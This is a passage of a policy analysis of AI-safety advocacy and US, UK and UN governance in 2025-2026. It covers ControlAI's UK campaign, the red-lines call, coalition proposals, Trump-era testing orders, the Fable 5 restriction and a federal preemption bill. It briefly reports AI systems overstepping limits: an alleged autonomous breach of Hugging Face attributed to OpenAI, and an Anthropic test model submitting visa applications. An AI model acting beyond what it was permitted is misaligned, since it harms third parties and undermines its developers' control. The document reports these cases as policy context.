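| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 7 | About 4–6 |
| Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 10 | About 120–150 |

ControlAI therefore recruited MPs at about the same pace as Zero Hour and more slowly than the People's Pledge. It did so with no contacts in Parliament and on a subject that few MPs knew anything about, while the other campaigns could draw on years of public debate. The Big Ask's 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, which is a weaker commitment, but that campaign ended with a law.

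ControlAI's campaign has produced debates and draft legislation so far. In the Lords on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to call superintelligence an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, restrict work leading up to it, and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

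Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*) but was considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills without government support rarely become law in Britain.

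The campaign's main weakness is that it reaches backbenchers rather than the ministers whom companies meet. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Fewer lawmakers also signed the September letter than the statement on binding rules. The two lists were open for different lengths of time, but a ban is a harder request, and some of the 125 may not have meant to support one.

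Sobel combined the security framing with a call for a halt, which American organizations found difficult to do in 2025. He told Parliament that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The Future of Life Institute had made a similar argument to the White House. The argument was probably easier to make in Britain because most of the companies that would have to stop are foreign, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. For the same reason, a British ban alone would not affect most frontier development.

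### The call for red lines at the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a coalition asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the launch announcement from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said such limits should prevent harms such as engineered pandemics and mass disinformation. The lead organizers came from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The Global Call reports that more than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have since signed. American signatories include Dan Hendrycks, Max Tegmark, Encode and the Midas Project.

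The organizers offered examples of red lines, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and banning the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. They deliberately did not endorse any particular one, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made it easier for people who disagreed about the details to sign. It also postponed the hardest part, because a limit on what a model can do is useful only if someone can test whether a developer has crossed it.

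Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

The call did get the attention of the UN's leadership. In July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings. But *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that the UN set up the dialogue for governments and others "to deliberate", not to negotiate a treaty. Governments would also have to agree to any red lines, and in written submissions before the dialogue they ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance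 dialogue*.

The call's most unusual feature may be its Chinese supporters, who include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the AI developer Z.ai, and senior academics such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Some of these contacts predated the call. In July 2025 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that arranges meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, helped bring Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others together in Shanghai, where they also called for verifiable red lines.

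China is not a member of the network of testing institutes, so such meetings and joint statements are among the few ways safety organizations can reach Chinese experts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as an important first step. Their signatures on joint statements make it harder to claim that nobody in China would discuss limits, though they do not commit the Chinese government.

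### A trade coalition to prevent superintelligence

Some advocates want middle powers to do more than persuade. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* outlines a treaty that would start without either superpower. Its members would accept inspections and limits on dangerous AI research, then pressure all other countries to join.

Members would first apply pressure through trade, by ending exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restricting imports of AI services from them. Some middle powers have leverage because the chip industry depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If an outsider crossed agreed lines in its AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research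 as an imminent armed attack and claim the right to use force in self-defense.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, signing would put them at little disadvantage. As more countries joined, staying out would become a greater disadvantage, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. The proposal's supporters hope that the two would then prefer cooperation to racing.

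The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together easily pass the economic threshold, but they have only about 9 percent of the world's people. To meet the population requirement, the coalition would need India or a large group of other developing countries. Judging by the UN submissions, many of those governments want more access to AI before they want limits on it.

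An even bigger problem is that the United States could negotiate with members one at a time. It could offer one country data centers and access to its best models, and threaten another with tariffs or the loss of military protection. Each member would have a reason to take the offer before the others did. One of the people behind the proposal conceded that its first version did not address this and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might hold the coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join.

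The threat of force has a similar weakness. *Superintelligence Strategy* expected sabotage from rival great powers, which can protect themselves with nuclear weapons, but most middle powers depend on the United States for their defense and are unlikely to attack its data centers. This weakness becomes more serious over time, because the proposal's supporters admit that even full economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close.

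*The Closing Window* (2026) instead suggests building restraint around an agreement between the United States and China, with each country bringing in its allies. That would solve the leverage problem but leave safety organizations dependent on the White House again.

### A shared frontier developer

The second proposal would give middle powers a frontier developer of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these countries pool money, researchers, data and chips, with the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The 29 contributors include Bengio and staff of the Future of Life Institute, CeSIA and The Future Society.

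They argue that countries without frontier AI face a choice between dependency and weakness. If a country buys American or Chinese systems, the supplier can cut it off, copy its data or raise the price. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind. No single middle power can afford to compete, but the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so it makes sense for several countries to share that cost.

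The partnership would have a few central sites and many smaller ones, and its leaders could act without every member's consent. It would try to attract researchers who are uneasy about how private companies develop AI. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would also specialize in reliable systems for hospitals, governments and other users who cannot tolerate mistakes.

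The obstacle is the amount of computing power and money required. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They acknowledge that these figures cover one run and one cluster, while a leading developer may need several in a year.

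Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that the whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for roughly three million advanced chips and the data centers to house them. The five European "gigafactories" that the blueprint relies on would supply about 500,000 chips in total. Leicht warned that the chip figures might be far off, but they would have to be off by several times for the blueprint's resources to be enough. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods can make up for fewer chips, but Leicht thinks a rival with more computing power would probably find those methods first.

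American pressure would be a problem for this coalition too. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 for domestic reasons, and users in allied countries lost access as well. The shutdown strengthened the case for independence from American models, but it also showed how easily Washington could stop the project. According to a note in the blueprint, computing power in practice means American-made chips.

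A more basic difficulty for organizations worried about catastrophic risk is that a shared developer would add another competitor to the race, and many supporters of chip controls believe that risk falls when fewer actors have powerful AI. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible project could draw researchers away from careless companies and push those companies to improve. Competition for researchers might have that effect, but a partnership that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up would also be under pressure to skip safety precautions.

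Other analysts advise middle powers to secure a role in an AI industry led by other countries. Forethought, a research organization, recommends that they build the factories, robots and semiconductors that frontier developers will need, rather than frontier AI itself. Leicht's preferred strategy in *The Moonshot* is also to make the American AI industry depend on US allies. These plans are more realistic, but they are meant to protect the middle powers' wealth and independence. They would reduce catastrophic risk only if governments used their new bargaining power to ask for safety measures.

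### Whether staff and money moved

The evidence that attention moved abroad is much stronger than the evidence that American organizations sent staff and money there. Most of the people who led the foreign efforts already worked outside the United States. CeSIA is French, most contributors to the blueprint worked at European institutions, and the ControlAI team that briefs Parliament is British.

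American organizations mainly contributed their names and time, a much smaller commitment than the years of funding needed to open an office. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk, which *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits to ControlAI's work.

ControlAI is the clearest case of a safety organization adding staff across borders. In March 2026 it had only one employee in Canada and one in Germany, although the two had helped to brief more than 100 lawmakers. It planned to open in every G7 country but singled out the United States for a significant expansion. By then it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).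 That same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation announced its new state operation, another sign that American groups still saw more to gain at home.

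## The administration's return to oversight in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration again took an interest in testing frontier models. Between April and December it set up a voluntary review of models before release, used export law to shut one model down, and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Safety organizations that had switched from "safety" to "security" in early 2025 had bet that an administration with little patience for their broader concerns would still act against hackers and hostile states. It did so in 2026, but that alone does not prove that the organizations influenced it.

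### Claude Mythos Preview and the testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their own software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) judged the model to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but said its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

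At first the administration also tried to limit access to Mythos. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that experts soon realized other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. Restricting one model could therefore only delay wider access to those capabilities.

The warning was also awkward because it came from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In February the company had insisted that the Pentagon not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the two sides were still in court months later.

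In early May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). The agreements were voluntary, and CAISI has no power to block a release.

CAISI then took the announcement down. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, citing one unnamed person, reports that CAISI was told to do so while the White House worked out its own order. The center had also just changed leaders. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, lost the job within days of starting, and unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

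On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models with dangerous abilities should go through a process and be released only once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so Hassett was describing far stronger oversight than CAISI's agreements provide. Most safety organizations had not dared to ask this White House for that much.

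### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours before. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He was justifying a delay to government testing with the race with China, which safety organizations had used in 2025 to defend such testing.

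On 2 June, Trump privately signed an executive order very similar to the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies the main difference as how long the government may examine a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30. David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly raised the concerns that caused the delay. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won that dispute but lost the larger one.

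The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a voluntary procedure for developers. A company finishing a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the company can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The partners' early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

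The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though several accounts describe them as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer officials a week or nothing, and the order has no penalty for refusing. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its binding instructions apply to federal agencies, which had to strengthen their own computer defenses and set up a clearinghouse where industry could voluntarily help find and patch software flaws.

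Daily, Halse and colleagues report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the White House said on social media it was not conducting oversight of AI models. Another law firm's note, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that classified benchmarks and a review window are significant infrastructure even when nobody has to use them. Cooksey also said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. That fear seems reasonable, because it is easier to make a working review compulsory than to build one from nothing.

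Goldman called the administration's plans broadly similar to Biden's. Both include testing models before release, but the details differ much more. Biden's order required companies to report, set a public threshold in computing power, and named weapons, hacking and evasion of human control as dangers. Trump's order makes participation voluntary, keeps its threshold secret and covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen, or one that deceived its own developers, unless the model was also good at hacking.

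The order assigned the framework's design to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and did not mention CAISI. But *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) found in October that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had put top models through them. CAISI is part of that department, so it probably does some of the work.

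A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. It requires testing of AI systems that defense and intelligence agencies use, and lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Klare links the second provision to the quarrel with Anthropic.

### Export controls against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the government used export controls to shut Fable 5 down for everyone.

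This action was compulsory, whereas the order of 2 June had set out only voluntary steps for developers. The two are legally compatible. Although the order creates no licensing system, it leaves agencies' existing powers in place, including control over exports. A developer could therefore cooperate at every voluntary step and still have its model restricted. The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, seven weeks after the government acted.

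Some safety organizations had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. The government had now stopped one, but these organizations had imagined a testing agency that applied known criteria. Officials instead used export law against a company they were already fighting in court, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they were judging the risk or continuing the dispute. Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2, in public use by November, so the restriction did not keep such models off the market permanently.

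### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, the AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball attributes the pressure partly to those calls and partly to a large number of AI security incidents. The best known was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A class-action lawsuit alleges that OpenAI is responsible and that an autonomous system carried out the breach.

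On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls to monitor each model's "capabilities and alignment", and staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. They also promised outside audits and an independent board committee to review progress. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

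Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Asked about policing the models, Trump said they were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them.

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In official names, "super intelligence" therefore means AI. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first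 term.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a vice chair and senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar problems early. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

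On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's promises. By 31 December each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

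| Measure in 2026 | What it asks for | Who runs it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Access to models before and after release | CAISI | Voluntary |
| Executive order, 2 June | Up to 30 days' access to models that are strong at hacking | NSA sets the threshold; Commerce manages the reviews | Voluntary for developers |
| Restriction of Fable 5, 12 June | An end to access to the model | Federal government, under export law | Compulsory |
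| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits, board review | The six companies | Voluntary, with no stated penalty |
| Reporting system, planned in October | Early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks | Super Intelligence Force | Warning from officials, but no new rule |
| Deadlines, 3 December | Safety team, auditor and timetable by 31 December | The six companies | Voluntary |

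Scott Kupor, another vice chair, thinks voluntary measures can still put pressure on companies. According to Curi, he and other officials believe that audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law. The idea seems to be that a company could be sued for misleading investors if it tells them its controls are strong while its own auditor tells the board otherwise. That is a real threat to companies that sell shares to the public. But it protects investors from false statements, and a company that disclosed weak controls would face much less legal risk.

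Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have a self-regulatory body that can fine them, and an AI version would need the same power to reassure anyone.

### Why the administration changed course

The most popular explanation, that AI became too dangerous to ignore, also has the best direct evidence. Hassett named Mythos as the first of the models that made a system necessary. The June order also defines its threshold entirely by hacking ability, which is what one would expect if a model's hacking ability had just frightened officials.

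Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI would have liked to credit his own campaign, but he told The New York Times in February that the political winds had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". That was two months before Mythos, so the model probably accelerated a change that had already begun.

The shock of Mythos probably would not have moved every government in the same direction, since even this administration was divided. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worked privately for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael remained wary of anything that might slow development. Trump refused one version of the order and signed another twelve days later. Mythos can explain why the administration acted in the spring and concentrated on hacking, but not why the review became voluntary, why the benchmark became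 secret, or why Michael, one of the skeptics, got the job of building the reporting system.

There is much less evidence for the second explanation, that safety organizations had prepared the ideas and people the administration then needed. In 2025 the organizations had argued for keeping CAISI, the government's testing center, and by May 2026 it had done 40 evaluations. But the White House left CAISI out of the order and had its announcement removed. The one recent appointee with a background at the field's best-known company held the post for only days. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including the first director of the AI Safety Institute, may have contributed to its bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. So staff connections were sometimes a handicap, at least in this administration.

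Some of the measures resemble the organizations' proposals. In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for a voluntary channel for reporting dangerous behavior by AI, and the task force is building something similar. The News International notes that internal controls and outside auditors were already in state and federal drafts. The Illinois law on yearly audits was less than three months old when the companies signed the accord. Promising the White House an auditor was a smaller concession once they knew Illinois would require one anyway.

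That is the strongest argument for the organizations' influence, but it is circumstantial. The June order does not credit any outside group. In coverage of the order's drafting and of the accord, officials and executives shape the text, and no official mentions a safety organization's proposal or a meeting with one. Auditors and board committees are also ordinary tools of corporate finance, and Kupor defends them as such, so the administration did not need to take the idea from Illinois. An annotated draft of the accord, or testimony from someone who wrote it, could change this assessment.

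Public and electoral pressure explains the accord better than it explains the June order. Trump signed the order without a ceremony, and the White House denied that it was oversight, which makes it unlikely that the order was meant to win over worried voters. More than 60 of his supporters had asked in May for mandatory testing and approval, but the order required neither. The accord, by contrast, came five weeks before the midterm elections, with the executives at one table and reporters waiting outside. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes it as responding to, or at least coinciding with, growing calls for tighter guardrails. Kupor came close to admitting this motive a week later, when he said that the task force had an obligation to show Americans "that we take the anxieties and the concerns seriously".

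Still, Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centers, despite opposition in many of the places where companies want to build them. If he had been thinking only about votes, he would probably have done this on another day. The task force also set the auditor deadline a month after the election, so either public pressure had outlasted the vote or the security incidents were enough to keep officials working.

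The evidence on whether security framing worked is mixed. The organizations correctly guessed which dangers this administration would act on, but officials could have learned from Anthropic, without any think tank submissions, that Mythos was good at hacking. The June order also leaves out loss of control, the gap that the Center for AI Policy had warned about in February 2025. Loss of control returned to federal documents only in the autumn, through the word "alignment" in the accord and the science advisers' brief on "model control". By then AI systems had misbehaved in public, and the companies signing the accord routinely used that vocabulary.

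### How safety organizations and other critics responded

Safety organizations had wanted the government to examine models before release, so few had reason to oppose the measures outright. Their main complaint was about enforcement. Safety advocates told reporters that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the terms as voluntary commitments. The same issue announced Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. In March 2025, the center's lobbying arm had appealed to the White House on deterrence and competitiveness, without mentioning loss of control. The center apparently now saw more opportunity to ask for restraint, or less reason to wait for this White House to provide it.

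Several of the sharper criticisms came from outside the organizations that concentrate on catastrophic risk. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed with Pascal about what the accord is but took nearly the opposite view of whether it is enough, welcoming it as a path toward self-regulation, though with questions left open.

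Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit that works on AI security, worried in May about dependence on the developers because his institute had identified 23 security risks inside frontier models that only the vendors could see and manage. He wanted any federal guidance to open the models to outside scrutiny, and feared that the government would ask the developers, whom he called "the foxes", to guard models they had built in secret. The accord did not remove this problem, since the companies hire the auditors themselves. Illinois has written rules on auditors' independence and on what they may see, but the one-page accord has little room for such rules.

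The government's secrecy adds to the difficulty. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public test of hacking ability would also help attackers. But outside organizations cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to companies they like and dislike. Five weeks before the restriction on Fable 5, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, called evaluations "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

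Others objected that the government had too little expertise of its own. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, said CAISI's absence from the order was "hard to ignore" and would make people ask whether its role was shrinking. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, pointed to a "talent exodus" from government. He also noted that the companies raising alarms profit from advertising how powerful their models are, and he saw this as a reason the government should be able to check their claims itself. Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, said in 2026 that CAISI was underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. Safety organizations had asked for more CAISI funding in 2025, as one of their most modest requests, and by the end of 2026 they could quote Trump's allies in support of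 it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an AI safety legal institute, did not wait for the task force. It and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought the class action over the Hugging Face breach against OpenAI in California state court. The plaintiffs rely on a state law against computer intrusion and, citing California's frontier AI law, argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the system acted on its own. If a court accepts that argument, developers will have a legally binding reason to control their models, which the accord does not give them.

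## The dispute over trading state laws for a federal law

The administration's 2026 measures were mostly voluntary. In June 2026 two House members proposed a bill that would have made testing and reporting compulsory for every developer in the country, and would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Safety organizations had easily united against the 2025 moratorium because it offered nothing in return. The new bill offered much of what they had been asking for, so they had to decide how much state power to give up for it.

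### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June as a discussion draft, which lawmakers publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

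The draft was 269 pages long, and much of it dealt with schools, layoffs and research. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the rules for frontier AI in the first title. They closely follow California's requirements that large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents, with the reports going to CAISI. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation lasted, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million.

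The draft went further than any state on audits. Large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor whose license CAISI could grant or revoke. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would judge whether a developer's framework was good enough as well as whether the developer followed it. Roll Call reported that the audits would take place twice a year. NetChoice, a technology trade group that otherwise welcomed the effort, called this an "aggressive auditing regime".

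Bullock found a gap in the audit rules. CAISI could fine a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the draft did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate and the developer did nothing. He also thought the whistleblower section added little. It protected employees who reported violations of federal law, as state laws already do, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

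The draft would give CAISI its own statute, move it out of NIST, and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call noted that CAISI's authorities would end three years after the bill became law. The override of state laws would end at the same time, so states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again.

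### What "specifically regulating" would mean

The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted general laws that also apply to AI, laws on how people use or deploy AI, and ordinary lawsuits for damages. "Development" meant a developer's work on a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

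Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act shows why the draft's wording mattered. It is one of many state laws meant to protect children from harmful chatbots, and places duties on "operators" of AI systems. A court reading the draft narrowly would look at the Idaho law's stated subject, which is operators rather than the training of models, so the law would survive. Some commentators thought the draft would override only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and future laws like them.

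On a broad reading, the court would ask what the Idaho law does in practice. If the law required a chatbot to avoid certain conversations with children, and retraining the underlying model were the only reliable way to achieve this, the law would in effect regulate development and the federal act would override it. If a filter added after release worked just as well, the law would have a better chance. Judges would have to decide whether it did, but engineers might disagree, and the answer could change as filters improved.

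Bullock expected courts to prefer the broad reading, although he was unsure what would happen to Idaho's law. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he placed its scope between those of two phrases that courts already know. "Relating to" is wider and would cover any state law connected to AI. "Expressly regulates", which appears in the federal law on junk email, is narrower and covers only state laws that explicitly name the forbidden subject.

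Judges interpreting similar wording in other statutes have looked at a state law's effects. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the ban worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". The court reasoned that if the ban stood, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by presenting it as a rule about sales.

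Trahan's office contradicted the narrowest reading of the draft. According to Roll Call, the office said the draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks, neither of which is a frontier safety law.

Bullock thought that if an amendment clearly limited the override to frontier safety laws, most AI safety advocates, and groups such as child safety advocates, would support it or at least be neutral. Under this one-to-one trade, which he called "a very reasonable compromise", stronger federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits would replace state rules on the same subjects, and everything else would stay with the states.

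### Bullock and Carson on the June draft

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but he thought it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

He supports the framework because he thinks AI might create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. The government may then have to regulate AI heavily, and he argues that only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional role to do so. Since nobody can build a competent regulator in a few months, he thinks the work has to begin before the emergency.

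The draft would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules, and Bullock valued that power more than any single duty in the draft. The department could, for example, set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so that a vague one would no longer be enough to comply. It could also decide who is qualified to audit a developer, which Illinois left open. If no law passed, he expected officials to keep improvising, as they did when they used export controls to shut down Fable 5.

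This argument depends on the Commerce Department doing the job reasonably well, and Bullock admitted that Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little interest in AI safety. He answered that having the legal powers in place would still help officials who took the risks more seriously. The three-year limit weakens that answer. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, CAISI's powers would have expired at the end of 2029, less than a year into the next president's term.

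Bullock objected to the override mainly because it would have blocked future state laws as well as existing ones. States wrote their frontier safety laws as a first step, and as AI becomes more dangerous they will probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Since Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, the override might have left the country for years with rules designed for the models of 2026. Bullock also thought it made no political sense to give up popular child safety laws for a bill with no child safety provisions.

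Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called restricting state lawmakers "a generational mistake", according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the bill would replace the minimum protections in state laws with a federal maximum. The group had already spent a month collecting thousands of petitions in Trahan's home state with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others, and it launched advertisements there in the week she released the draft. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states then wrote to Congress opposing the override, in a letter led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican.

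Bullock and Carson agreed on more than their language suggests. Neither objected to federal rules as such, but both opposed the draft as written. They thought that the override would reach well beyond frontier safety, and that states had been quicker than Congress to deal with new harms.

They disagreed about what the draft was worth. Carson said it gave large technology companies "a pass to move fast and break things". This criticism is unfair to the sections on frontier developers, which were stricter than any state law. It better describes the draft's approach to harm to children or artists, where it threatened state laws and put little in their place. Bullock's article set most of those subjects aside to concentrate on catastrophic risk, while Carson's group was campaigning with organizations that put them first. The group could have lost its allies over a deal that improved frontier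 safety at the expense of child safety.

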